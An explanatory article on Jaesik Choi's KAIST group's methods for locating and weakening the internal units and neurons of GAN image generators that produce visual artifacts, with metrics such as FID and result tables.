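# Jaesik Choi's research on finding and correcting internal units of generative networks

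## How image generators are built and how their defects were first traced to units

Jaesik Choi is a professor at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) in South Korea and directs a centre for explainable AI, the study of why trained networks produce the outputs they do. Choi has headed the company INEEJI since 2019, according to Choi's *Curriculum Vitae*.

In 2021 and 2022, Choi's group published three methods for finding the internal parts of an image generator that produce visible defects, such as a face without a neck, and weakening those parts to improve the image. The methods don't require retraining the generator, and they build on a few years of earlier work on how such generators store the content of their images.

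### From a latent code to an image

The image generators studied here are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator scores how real both real photographs and generated images look, and training uses that score to adjust the generator. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) describes the discriminator as an adjustable yardstick that developers discard once training ends. Diffusion and flow models, which turn noise into a picture over many small steps, have since replaced GANs as the main image generators.

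The generator that Karras and colleagues built for faces starts from 512 random numbers, the latent code. Its first layer turns them into 512 grids of 4×4 values. Each later layer computes new grids from the previous ones, and after every second layer the grids double in width and height until they reach 1024×1024. The number of grids falls from 512 in the coarse layers to 16 in the finest, and a last step combines those 16 into the image's red, green and blue channels.

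Each such grid is a unit (also called a feature map or channel), and each value in it is a neuron. An 8×8 layer with 512 units therefore has 32,768 neurons. A unit's grid covers the whole image, and a high value in its top left mostly affects the top left of the image, so it makes sense to ask whether a unit's high values line up with a tree or a defect.

Researchers call the defects artifacts. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (Tousi, Jeong and colleagues, 2021), the first of the three papers from Choi's group, lists the common ones. In faces, the hair blends into the background or has holes in it, the neck is missing, or a pattern appears where the head should be. Some churches are transparent, and others have roofs and walls that run into each other. Some bedrooms have no bed, and others have walls that do not meet or surfaces that look painted. By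 these criteria, the group judged 38.71% of one generator's faces, 16.79% of its churches and 40.91% of its bedrooms to be defective. These shares depend on how strict the criteria are, but they are too high for the defects to be rare accidents.

Tousi and colleagues found that the discriminator's scores for normal and defective face images overlap too much to separate the two, even though it is trained to tell real images from fake ones.

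### PGGAN and StyleGAN2

Most of the experiments use the 2017 generator, Progressive GAN (PGGAN). It is named for its training, in which both networks start at 4×4 pixels and the developers add finer layers step by step, so that the generator learns the coarse structure of a face before the detail. There are versions for faces, trained on CelebA-HQ (30,000 photographs), and for scenes such as churches and bedrooms, trained on the larger LSUN collection. In PGGAN the latent code enters only at the first layer, and the weights after that are the same for every image. A list of bad units compiled from one batch of images can therefore apply to all others.

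StyleGAN2 is less convenient in this respect because its effective weights differ from image to image. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) describe the design in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*. A small network first converts the latent code into an intermediate code, which the generator uses to compute a scaling factor for every unit in every layer. The generator then multiplies each layer's weights by that layer's factors.

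The same paper reports that most images from the first StyleGAN had blobs resembling water droplets. Karras and colleagues found the blob in every unit from the 64×64 layers onward, even when it hardly showed in the final picture, so there was no small set of droplet units to switch off. The blob also seems to have been necessary, since perhaps 0.1% of images lacked it and those were badly corrupted. The researchers traced it to a step that normalised each unit separately and so erased information about the units' relative strengths. They hypothesised that one strong local spike dominates the statistics and lets the generator control signal strength everywhere else. Removing the normalisation removed the droplets, but it meant changing the architecture and training a new network.

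### Measuring quality and overlap

To tell whether a repair has worked, researchers need numbers. The commonest is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). It passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through an image classifier called Inception, summarises each set of resulting feature vectors by its mean μ and covariance Σ, and measures the distance between the two summaries:

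$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here r stands for real and g for generated, and a lower FID is better. FID's weakness is that it combines how realistic the images are and how varied they are into one number. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) compared four StyleGAN setups and found that two had nearly the same FID, although one produced good but less varied faces and the other produced faces that were almost all broken.

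Their alternative measures precision and recall separately. They convert 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images into feature vectors and draw a sphere around each real one, just large enough to reach its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated images.

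Both of these describe sets of images, while the Realism Score, from the same paper, rates a single image. It divides the radius of each real image's sphere by the distance between that real image and the generated one, then takes the largest result. An image at distance 1.6 from a real photograph whose sphere has radius 2 scores at least 1.25. Higher is better, and a score of 1 or more means that the image lies inside a sphere. A later paper involving Choi's group, *Rarity Score* (2022), points out that the score can also be high where real images are close together, which makes it unsuitable for finding rare images. A rise in Realism Score therefore cannot show whether a repair kept what was unusual about a picture.

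Perceptual path length, introduced in the original StyleGAN paper, *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), measures the smoothness of the generator. To compute it, one picks a point on a path between two random latent codes, moves a tiny step along the path (one ten-thousandth of the way, in the version that *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) gives), and measures how different the two resulting images look. One then divides that difference by the square of the step and averages over many paths. Low values mean that small changes in the code cause small changes in the picture.

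Smoothness tracks image quality where FID does not. In the StyleGAN2 work, two generators of cat pictures had the same FID of 8.53 but differed in smoothness, with path lengths of 924 and 387. Within a single generator, images from smooth neighbourhoods looked coherent and images from jumpy ones looked broken. Karras and colleagues suggested that, because training penalises broken images, the easiest way to make fewer of them is to stretch the region of latent codes that gives good ones, which squeezes the bad images into small regions where the output changes fast. This remains a hypothesis, but it gives a reason to look for defects in the geometry of the latent space. The paper also attributes a weakness of FID, precision and recall to the classifiers behind them, which respond more to texture than to shape, so a cat with convincing fur and an impossible body can score higher than a person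 would rate it.

The last measure, intersection over union (IoU), compares the locations of two regions by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. Suppose a unit is active on 45 pixels of an image and a defect occupies 35, with 20 pixels in common. Together they cover 60 pixels, so the IoU is 20/60, or 0.33. IoU ranges from 0 for regions that don't overlap to 1 for identical regions.

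### GAN Dissection

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) first used intersection over union (IoU) to match the units of a generator to objects. They enlarged a unit's grid to image size and kept the area where the value exceeded a threshold. A separate segmentation network, trained to label every pixel of a scene, marked where the trees, tables or windows were. They then labelled the unit according to the IoU of the two areas over many images. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. Units in a church generator matched trees, domes, grass and towers. These labels are loose, because Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching an object from an IoU of just 0.05, provided that its pixel accuracy was above 0.75. Units that matched objects were almost absent in the first layer and common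 in layers 4 to 7. From layer 10 on, units matched edges, colours and materials instead.

A match by itself shows only that a unit and an object occur together. To test whether units cause objects to appear, Bau and colleagues set chosen units to zero while the generator was running, which is called ablation, or forced them to a high value. Ablating 20 of 512 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. Forcing "door" units on in a church scene added doors to buildings, in a style that suited the building, but not to trees or sky. A unit's effect also depends partly on later layers, because the same change in an early layer grew in later layers at some places and had no visible effect at others. Bau and colleagues could not say how the later layers suppress the change.

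They then treated artifacts as another kind of object. The segmentation network had no category for defects, so they could not use IoU to identify the responsible units and found them in two other ways.

In the manual method, a person looks at the ten images from a sample of 1,000 that most activate each unit, and flags the units whose images show noticeable artifacts. Finding 20 such units among the 512 in layer 4 typically took 10 minutes.

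The automatic route replaces the person with FID. It generates 200,000 images and, for each unit, selects the 10,000 that activate it most. It then computes the FID between those 10,000 and 50,000 real photographs. The 20 units with the worst scores become the suspects. Ten of them were also on the manual list. *GAN Dissection* reports these results:

| Units set to zero in layer 4 | FID afterwards |
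| --- | --- |
| None | 43.16 |
| 20 chosen at random | 43.17 |
| 20 chosen by hand | 27.14 |
| 20 with the highest FID | 27.6 |
| Both lists together (30 units) | 26.1 |

The random row matters most here because it rules out the possibility that removing any 20 units would have helped. Bau and colleagues measured the manual repair on 10,000 images that strongly activate the flagged units, where defects should be most common, so 43.16 is not the FID of the generator's ordinary output. Choosing units by FID and then judging the repair by FID is also somewhat circular. Human raters provide a check on the hand-picked units. They preferred the repaired image to the original in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% after random ablation. An abstract of a later talk on the same work, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), *On the Units of GANs*, gives different figures, with FID falling from 52.87 to 32.11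 and a preference of 79.0%. It does not explain the change, but the relative improvement in FID is close, at 39% against the earlier 37%.

Surprisingly, two lists that share only half their units repair the images about equally well. Either many units contribute to the same defects, so that several selections of 20 would work, or FID improves partly for reasons unrelated to defects. The second possibility is a problem for the automatic method. If a unit draws only one kind of building, the 10,000 images selected for it will all show that kind. Such a set can differ greatly from the full range of real photographs, and so have a high FID, even if none of its images are flawed. Tousi and colleagues later showed an example of a high-FID unit whose images looked natural.

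### Repair through the latent code

Another group left the generator alone and changed its input. Shen and colleagues set out the approach in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) and extended it in a journal version, *InterFaceGAN* (2020). They assume that for any yes-or-no property of a face, such as wearing glasses, a flat boundary divides the latent codes that have it from those that lack it. If **n** is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, with length 1, then **n**·**z** tells how far a code **z** lies from the boundary and on which side. Adding a multiple of **n** to the code,

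$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{edit}} = \mathbf{z} + \alpha\,\mathbf{n}$$

strengthens or weakens the property, depending on the sign of α.

A classifier supplied the labels for glasses, age and pose, but Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 bad images by hand for image quality. They fitted a linear support vector machine, a standard method for finding the flat boundary that best separates two groups, then moved the codes of defective faces toward the good side. The move can be short because a code of 512 random numbers has less than a one-in-a-million chance of lying more than 5 units from any given boundary, while a typical code is about 23 units long.

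Directions for different properties can overlap. For example, if the quality direction is not perpendicular to the age direction, repairing a face also makes it older or younger. Shen and colleagues fix this by subtracting from the quality direction its component along the age direction, but this requires knowing in advance which properties to protect. Using a single quality boundary also assumes that missing necks and patterned backgrounds lie on the same side of it.

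Moving the code replaces a defective image with a similar one from the same generator, but the next random code can produce the same defect, so each defective image needs its own correction. Ablation changes the generator once, for every image, and may therefore also damage images that had no defects. It gives more information about the cause because it identifies a place in the network, while a boundary in the latent space shows only which inputs produce defective images. Choi's group chose to work on the units, and first needed a map of where the defect lies in each image, which Bau and colleagues had lacked.

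## Scoring units with labelled images and weakening them layer by layer

The discriminator's overlapping scores make it a poor detector of defects, and Tousi and colleagues found that the scores also don't reflect how bad a defect is. Two faces with similar background problems got different scores. A single score per image also doesn't show where the defect is.

Choosing units by FID, as the automatic method in *GAN Dissection* does, can also mislead. The high-FID unit with natural-looking images mentioned earlier, unit 134 in layer 6 of PGGAN's church generator, ranks fifth for removal among that layer's 512 units. Tousi and colleagues instead started from human judgements of what counts as a defect.

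### From hand labels to a defective score

Choi and his colleagues labelled 2,000 generated images as normal or artifact, with separate criteria for faces, churches and bedrooms. They then trained a classifier to sort images into artifacts, normal generated images and real photographs. The classifier is ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, with one new layer on top. They trained only that layer, so there were few weights to learn from the 2,000 labels.

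A label applies to a whole image, and outlining every defect by hand would have taken much longer. The group used Grad-CAM to get an approximate outline from the classifier. This method, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, shows which areas of an image raise a classifier's score for a given class. It takes the grids $A^k$ that the classifier's last convolutional layer produces and computes how strongly the class score $y$ responds to each value in them. Averaging these responses over a grid gives one weight per grid, and the mask is the weighted sum of the grids:

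$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here Z is the number of positions in a grid, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only areas that raise the score remain. The mask is coarse because it has the resolution of the classifier's last grids (14×14 in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used). It marks the rough area of a missing neck or a patterned background but doesn't trace its edge.

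Grad-CAM also sometimes highlights places that played no part in the classifier's decision. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that its averaging step causes this. But they proved that it can't happen in a network that averages each of its last grids to a single number and feeds those numbers into one final layer. The classifier of Tousi and colleagues has this design, so if one of its masks covers the wrong area, the classifier probably learned the wrong thing.

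The next step compares the masks with the generator's units. For each unit, the method keeps only the highest 0.5% of its values, counted over all images, and enlarges the resulting area to the size of the mask. It computes the IoU of the two areas for each image, and the unit's defective score (DS) is the average over all N artifact images:

$$DS_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{IoU}(A_{u,i},\, L_i)$$

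In this formula, $A_{u,i}$ is the area where unit u is active in image i, and $L_i$ is that image's artifact mask. If a unit had IoUs of 0.2, 0 and 0.1 on three defective images, its score would be 0.1.

The 0.5% threshold is strict. A unit in layer 6 has a 16×16 grid (256 positions), so on average just over one position per image passes. Most units must therefore have low raw scores, and their ranking is what matters. The score is also averaged over defective images only, so a unit's usefulness in normal images doesn't directly lower it.

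### Why ablating one layer falls short

Tousi and colleagues first tried the simplest intervention, setting the 20 units with the highest DS in layer 6 to zero. They compared this with ablating the 20 units with the highest FID. Neither ablation did much harm to images of normal churches. Ablating the DS units removed a shadow from a defective church and kept the building's outline, while ablating the FID units did this less well. Both failed on a church with a hole in its wall and on another with a texture error.

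To find out why, the group looked at what each unit draws. They generated 20,000 images, picked the 20 in which a given unit was most active, averaged the layer's grids over those 20 and used the generator to turn the average into a picture. For some units, such as unit 155 in the church generator, the picture is clear and the 20 images share an obvious subject. For others, such as unit 278, the picture is blurred and the images have no single theme.

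When the researchers grouped the units by the kind of defect in these pictures, they found several units for each kind. This explains why the texture error persisted. Neither list of 20 contained all the units involved, so the remaining ones could still produce it. The error went away when they picked 15 texture-error units by hand and ablated them.

Ablating more units can reduce an artifact further, but it also damages the rest of the image. In one church picture, a stain in the top right corner shrank as more units were ablated, while the trees and the building got steadily worse. In all three generators, FID rose roughly exponentially with the number of units ablated in layer 6.

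### Sequential correction

The group weakened many units slightly across several layers instead of switching off a few in one layer. They chose the early layers because previous research had found that these determine an image's general content, while later layers determine local detail.

Sequential correction starts at the first convolutional layer. The generator computes the layer's units as usual, and the algorithm selects the 20% with the highest defective scores. It shrinks each of these according to the rule

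$$h := \lambda\,(1 - DS)\,h$$

where h stands for the unit's values, λ is 0.9 and DS is the defective score after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. The next layer then computes its units from these reduced values, and the algorithm repeats the selection and shrinking there. After layer 6, the stopping layer, the generator finishes the image without further changes.

If a selected unit has a DS of 0.8 and an activation of 5 at some position, its new activation there is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) × 5 = 0.9. With a DS of 0.3, the same activation would fall only to 3.15. Setting λ to 0 would turn the rule into ordinary ablation. Each of these layers has 512 units, so the algorithm weakens about 100 units per layer and 600 in total. The scores and the list of units are the same for every image, so correcting a new image doesn't require the classifier.

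Tousi and colleagues chose the settings through experiments on faces. Weakening 20% of the units in each layer gave the best FID. FID differed little among the early stopping layers they tried but rose sharply at layers 9 and 12. The average Realism Score of 1,000 defective faces was highest when they stopped at layer 6.

A local variant replaces the factor λ(1 − DS) with 1 − L, where L is the image's own Grad-CAM mask, reduced to the size of the layer's grid. Where the mask is 0.8, an activation of 5 falls to 1, and outside the mask it stays at 5, so the rest of the picture changes little. However, the classifier must first process the defective image to produce the mask, and the generator must then make the image again.

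### How much the repairs improved the images

The main test used 1,000 hand-labelled defective images from each of the three PGGAN generators. The researchers corrected all of them with each method and computed the FID against 1,000 real photographs. They also measured the uncorrected images and 1,000 normal ones for comparison. These are all the results:

| Set of generated images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
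| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defective, uncorrected | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| High-FID units ablated, one layer | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| High-DS units ablated, one layer | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Sequential correction | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal, uncorrected | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The sequential method has the lowest FID of the four interventions in every column. For churches, the FID gap between defective and normal images is 46.95 − 22.37 = 24.58, and the correction lowered FID by 22.99, closing about 94% of the gap. It closed 64% of the gap for bedrooms and 23% for faces. The group had tuned the settings on faces, so tuning can't explain the much larger gain on churches.

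Choosing units by DS in a single layer already gives most of the improvement on bedrooms and more than half of that on churches. It closes 57% of the gap for churches, 51% for bedrooms and 12% for faces. Sequential correction differs from this in at least two ways, because it acts on six layers and shrinks units instead of zeroing them. The table doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

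The FID-based list should have an advantage in this test, since it selects units by the same measure later used to evaluate the repair. It still did worse than DS in every case, and on faces it did worse than random ablation. The overlap between the two lists may help explain this. In the paper's supplement, Tousi and colleagues show the top 15 units in layer 6 by each score, and the lists share ten units for bedrooms, five for churches and one for faces. So the FID method does best where its units overlap most with those chosen using human labels, although three generators are too few to establish a pattern.

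The absolute FID values in the table are probably too high, because FID is overestimated when there are few images. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves for idealised data that the number of images needed for an accurate estimate grows with the square of the number of features. Inception normally supplies 2,048 features, whose square is over four million, but the test used only 1,000 images. In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) measured PGGAN's faces with 50,000 images and got a score of 9.94. The normal faces in the table score 29.80, even though they exclude the defective ones, so the small sample probably accounts for much of that score.

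Chong and Forsyth found that this error depends on the generator, and a generator with 600 weakened units is in effect a different one. The error may therefore differ between rows, in which case it would not cancel out in the shares above. It could hardly produce the 23-point drop for churches, but it could account for the 1.45 points on faces, particularly as the table gives no margins of error.

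### What human raters saw

The human ratings are more favourable for faces. Raters looked at 500 images per dataset after sequential correction, labelled each as normal or artifact by the original criteria, and noted whether it had improved. The table gives averages over the raters, followed by the shares on which all of them agreed:

| Dataset | Now normal | Improved | All raters: normal | All raters: artifact |
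| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | 53.0% | 96.0% | 43.2% | 37.2% |
| Churches | 54.5% | 86.1% | 40.8% | 31.8% |
| Bedrooms | 46.8% | 95.5% | 33.4% | 39.8% |

About half of the defective images became acceptable, and most of the others improved, but not enough to be acceptable. The raters disagreed on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the images, which shows how much the boundary between normal and defective depends on the rater.

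FID and the raters' judgments differ on where the method works best. By FID, corrected church images are almost as good as normal ones, but the raters still found defects in nearly half of them. The FID for faces barely changed, yet raters saw an improvement in almost all of them. This may be because a stain on a forehead is obvious to a person but barely changes the features that FID compares.

The raters judged only the output of the sequential method, a weakness that the ratings in *GAN Dissection* did not have. Without a comparison group of images corrected at random, or not at all, it's unclear how many defective images they would have called normal on a second look anyway. They also had to choose between "improved" and "not improved", so they couldn't record that an image had become worse.

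The ratings give a rough estimate of how much the correction would improve a generator's ordinary output. If the share that raters relabelled as normal applied to all defective images, the artifact rate would fall from about 39% to 18% for faces, from 17% to 8% for churches and from 41% to 22% for bedrooms. This is a best case, since it assumes that the correction never spoils a normal image. Tousi and colleagues show many normal images that still look good after correction, but they report neither FID nor ratings for them. Those measurements matter because the method changes every image the generator makes, and most of them are normal before correction.

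### StyleGAN2 and U-net GAN

The group also tried the method on two newer face generators, StyleGAN2 and U-net GAN, both trained on another photo collection, Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ). U-net GAN feeds the latent code into every layer. A fixed list of bad units makes little sense for StyleGAN2, because its weights effectively change with each image. The researchers instead scored the units separately for each image by comparing them with that image's Grad-CAM mask. They still used the classifier they had trained on PGGAN's faces.

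On 100 defective images from each generator, FID fell by 4% for StyleGAN2 (from 117.91 to 113.08) and by 1% for U-net GAN (from 145.15 to 143.85). With only 100 images, the FID values themselves mean very little. For comparison, *Controllable and Compositional Generation with Latent-Space Energy-Based Models* (2021) reports an FID of 20.87 for ordinary StyleGAN2 faces with 1,000 generated images. The example pictures show visible repairs, and for StyleGAN2 the scores improved as the stopping layer moved up to layer 6. But the numbers are weak evidence that the method carries over to these generators, and they don't show whether the generator's design or the borrowed classifier limited the gains.

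### Glasses, churches and turned heads

Some corrections removed things that were not defects, such as the glasses or sunglasses on several faces with a bad background. Tousi and colleagues describe this as improving the image by simplifying it, and suspect that the classifier had learned undesirable features.

That suspicion is plausible. If glasses were more common in the images labelled as artifacts, the classifier could have used them as a sign of a defect, and the masks would then cover the glasses. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of Grad-CAM and related methods, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) note more generally that a map can be faithful to the classifier and still reveal a shortcut that people don't want. Another possible explanation is that some units help to draw both glasses and defective backgrounds. Checking whether the masks cover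 glasses in otherwise normal faces would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such check.

Other corrections changed the whole picture. In one church, the unclear pattern on the door disappeared, but the building's structure also changed. In one portrait, the stains disappeared, but the hair became blond and the head turned. Tousi and colleagues attribute such side effects to the averaging in the defective score, which selects units that are bad over many images, so the correction weakens them even where they are useful. They suggest combining the global scores with each image's own mask.

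The group's later papers raise two further objections to the 2021 method. *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* (Jeong, Han and Choi, 2021) points to the cost of human annotation, and the method does need new criteria and labels for each kind of image. *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?* (Choi, Chang and Choi, 2022) adds that the method finds the units behind a defect but doesn't explain why the generator produces defects.

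## Finding defective neurons without labels

The group's two 2022 methods find the parts of a generator that cause defects without labels or a classifier. They use only the generator's activations and score single neurons instead of whole units.

Both build on the group's earlier idea of treating every neuron as a boundary in the latent space, from *An Efficient Explorative Sampling Considering the Generative Boundaries* (Jeon, Jeong and Choi, 2020). The boundary is the set of latent codes at which the neuron's value is exactly zero, and it separates the codes that activate the neuron from those that don't. It is flat for neurons in the first layer and bends in later layers. Together, a layer's boundaries divide the latent space into regions, and all codes in the same region activate the same neurons in that layer.

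To test whether images from one region look alike, Jeon and colleagues collected latent codes from the same region as a chosen code. A layer has thousands of boundaries, so they first learned which neurons mattered to the image and ignored the boundaries of the rest. PGGAN faces from one region shared a hair colour and head angle but had different hairstyles. They also varied less than faces from a ball of similar size around the same code. In layer 2, the standard deviation was 0.30 for the region and 0.52 for the ball. Regions from early layers fixed features such as the shape of the face, while those from later layers fixed features such as a moustache.

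So the pattern of active neurons carries information about what an image shows. The 2022 methods add the guess that a neuron active in only a small part of the latent space is more likely to produce a defect.

### Curvature of local activation

Jeong and colleagues illustrate this with a PGGAN face with a defective red background. Unit 179 in layer 6 was active over the red area, and unit 229 over the normal-looking mouth. They took one neuron from each unit and varied the latent code. The mouth neuron stayed active over a wide range of codes, but the background neuron was active only near the code that produced the image.

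Curvature of local activation (CLA) measures this difference. A neuron's activity can't be mapped over a 512-dimensional space, so the method changes one number of the code at a time and keeps the other 511 fixed. The right change point is the first point where the activation reaches zero as that number increases, and the left change point is the first as it decreases. If the activation doesn't reach zero within 30 units, the method uses the end of the search range as the change point.

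Let f(x) be the neuron's activation after a shift of x along the axis, and let $p_r$ and $p_l$ be the two change points, with $p_l$ negative. The method computes a slope toward each change point and then the curvature C:

$$s_r = \frac{f(p_r)-f(0)}{p_r}, \qquad s_l = \frac{f(p_l)-f(0)}{p_l}, \qquad C = \frac{s_r - s_l}{p_r - p_l}$$

CLA is the average of C over all the axes of the latent space.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4, which falls to zero at +2 and −3. The right slope is −4/2 = −2 and the left slope is 4/3 = 1.33, so C is (−2 − 1.33)/5, or about −0.67. If the activation reached zero only at +20 and −20, C would be (−0.2 − 0.2)/40 = −0.01. The minus sign means that the activation peaks at the code, and "high CLA" refers to the absolute value.

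When the activation does reach zero on both sides, the formula simplifies to minus the activation divided by the product of the two distances (in the first example, −4/6). CLA therefore depends on both how strongly a neuron activates and how narrow its active range is, and doubling the activation has the same effect as halving one of the distances. In saved stages of PGGAN's training, Jeong and colleagues saw the CLA of a defect-related unit rise when its active area shrank or when the values in a small area grew.

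The method scores a whole image by adding up the CLA of all 32,768 neurons in layer 4, counting only peaks for neurons with positive values and only dips for neurons with negative ones. This is slow because each image requires about 10,000 runs of the early layers, with 20 steps along each of 512 axes. On one graphics card, an image took 5.6 seconds with PGGAN and 26.4 seconds with StyleGAN2, so scoring 10,000 StyleGAN2 images would take about three days. The axes are independent, so using more cards would shorten this.

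The search range is also unusually large. The numbers in a latent code rarely exceed 4 in size, so a shift of 30 goes far beyond the generator's normal input. Jeong and colleagues preferred a large range so that the search would find change points, and the choice of range made little difference to detection in their tests on PGGAN faces.

### How well CLA finds and repairs bad images

The main test covered seven pairs of generator and dataset. For each pair, Jeong and colleagues generated 10,000 images and compared the 1,000 with the highest scores to the 1,000 with the lowest. They then corrected the high-CLA group by soft ablation up to layer 4, much as in sequential correction, but chose 100 units by their neurons' average CLA instead of by defective score. The table gives the average Realism Score (higher is better) and the perceptual path length (lower is smoother):

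| Generator and dataset | Realism, random images | Realism, low CLA | Realism, high CLA | Realism, high CLA after correction | Path length, low CLA | Path length, high CLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGGAN bedrooms | 1.028 | 1.042 | 1.017 | 1.002 | 243.9 | 683.3 |
| PGGAN churches | 1.036 | 1.059 | 1.012 | 1.000 | 213.7 | 558.0 |
| PGGAN faces | 1.076 | 1.132 | 1.011 | 1.018 | 114.9 | 443.7 |
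| StyleGAN2 cars | 1.066 | 1.084 | 1.044 | 1.061 | 920.7 | 1938.9 |
| StyleGAN2 cats | 1.048 | 1.071 | 1.027 | 1.047 | 1053.2 | 2060.4 |
| StyleGAN2 horses | 1.056 | 1.046 | 1.053 | 1.054 | 885.5 | 1552.5 |
| StyleGAN2 faces | 1.075 | 1.077 | 1.069 | 1.097 | 377.7 | 596.2 |

Path length is 1.6 to 3.9 times as high in the high-CLA group across all seven pairs. This is unsurprising, since both measures depend on how fast something changes with the latent code. Where many neurons switch off within a short distance, the picture probably changes quickly too. Jeong and colleagues note that path length, unlike CLA, needs an outside network to compare images, and that it measures a slope while CLA measures a curvature.

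Realism Score is the more independent check, and its results are weaker. It is lower for the high-CLA group in six pairs but higher for horses. For StyleGAN2 faces the gap is only 0.008, and the averages of random groups vary by about 0.004. Only PGGAN faces show a gap above 0.1. Realism Score can also be wrong about individual images. *Anomaly Score* (Hwang, Lee and Lee, 2023) gives an example in which the image with the highest Realism Score isn't the one people found most natural. Jeong and colleagues report no human ratings.

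Correction raised Realism Score by 0.001 to 0.028 in five pairs and lowered it for PGGAN's bedrooms and churches. Jeong and colleagues suggest that severe artifacts, as in those two cases, may need a more sophisticated method than simple ablation. That may be part of the explanation, but Tousi and colleagues got their best FID result on PGGAN churches with a similar kind of weakening. The two tests used different images and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but CLA may pick the wrong units for churches.

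The improvement for StyleGAN2 faces, by contrast, is strangely large. After correction, the supposedly worst images score 1.097, well above both random images and the low-CLA group, which should contain the best images. Removing defects alone should hardly lift them that far. Perhaps the correction also makes faces more typical, which tends to raise the Realism Score. Without a comparison with randomly chosen units, it's unclear how much of any gain comes from choosing units by CLA.

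### Why a bad neuron might have a small active region

Jeong and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on how GANs train. Close to a given latent code, one can approximate the generator and the discriminator as linear. The discriminator's score for the image then becomes a sum with one term per neuron, and a neuron with a negative term makes the image look less real. A training step changes the neuron's incoming weights by a multiple δ of its input **h**, which moves its value from a to

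$$a_{\text{new}} = a + \delta\,\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert^2$$

For an active neuron with a negative term, δ is negative, so the activation falls. If this happens for many codes, the region of latent space where the neuron is active shrinks. If training ends before the region disappears, a small one remains, and codes in it produce the defect.

This argument applies to the original GAN's loss function and to one latent code at a time. Jeong and colleagues leave the theoretical reason for the link open. The argument also requires the discriminator to penalise defects consistently, but Tousi and colleagues found that the fully trained discriminator's scores barely separate normal faces from defective ones. The penalty may act earlier in training, but the paper doesn't test this.

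A small active region can also have a harmless cause. A neuron that helps to draw hats should be active for few codes if few people in the training photographs wear hats. Curvature is similarly ambiguous in diffusion models. Liang, Chen and Lai (2026), in *Geometric Decoupling*, measured how quickly the direction of greatest change in the image rotates as the latent code moves. This curvature accompanied fine detail in normal images, but in images unlike the training data it was much higher and less closely linked to detail.

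### Switching off rarely active neurons

The second method replaces the local measurement with a count. Hwanil Choi, Jaesik Choi and colleagues ran 30,000 random latent codes through the generator and recorded how often each neuron's value was above zero. A neuron whose value is above zero for 6,000 of the codes has an activation rate of 20%. They call a neuron low-rate if its activation rate is at or below a set threshold, usually 30%.

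To repair an image, the algorithm sets every active low-rate neuron in the first chosen layer to zero. The generator then computes the following layers from the remaining values, and the algorithm repeats this step in each chosen layer. For StyleGAN2, the chosen layers are 0, 1 and 3, with grids of 4×4, 8×8 and 16×16 positions. Choi and colleagues call this method sequential ablation. Unlike sequential correction, it switches neurons off completely, but only at some positions of a unit's grid.

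Choi and colleagues chose the layers partly by looking at examples. One StyleGAN2 face had a strange object on its chin, and low-rate neurons clustered there in layers 5 and 7. Ablating neurons in layers 0, 1 and 3 was enough to remove the object. Continuing the ablation into later layers erased most of the background and changed the hairstyle.

They also tried the reverse, switching off the frequently active neurons. This made faces collapse but left oddities such as a blue patch in a cat picture. Switching off rarely active neurons removed distorted hands from portraits and watermarks from pictures of cats and churches. With a threshold of 50%, the images began to lose their individual features.

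To test the method numerically, the researchers labelled 10,000 StyleGAN2 faces by hand and found artifacts in 1,300 of them. The method doesn't use these labels to select neurons. The table shows the FID of those 1,300 images against 10,000 real photographs after different ablations. Without ablation, the FID was 48.9.

| Neurons set to zero | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layers 0, 1 | Layers 0, 1, 3 | Layers 0, 1, 3, 5 |
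| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate up to 10% | 48.7 | 46.9 | 41.5 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 38.3 |
| Rate up to 30% | 44.9 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 35.6 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
| Rate up to 50% | 36.3 | 31.6 | 33.4 | 30.9 | 38.5 | 56.7 |
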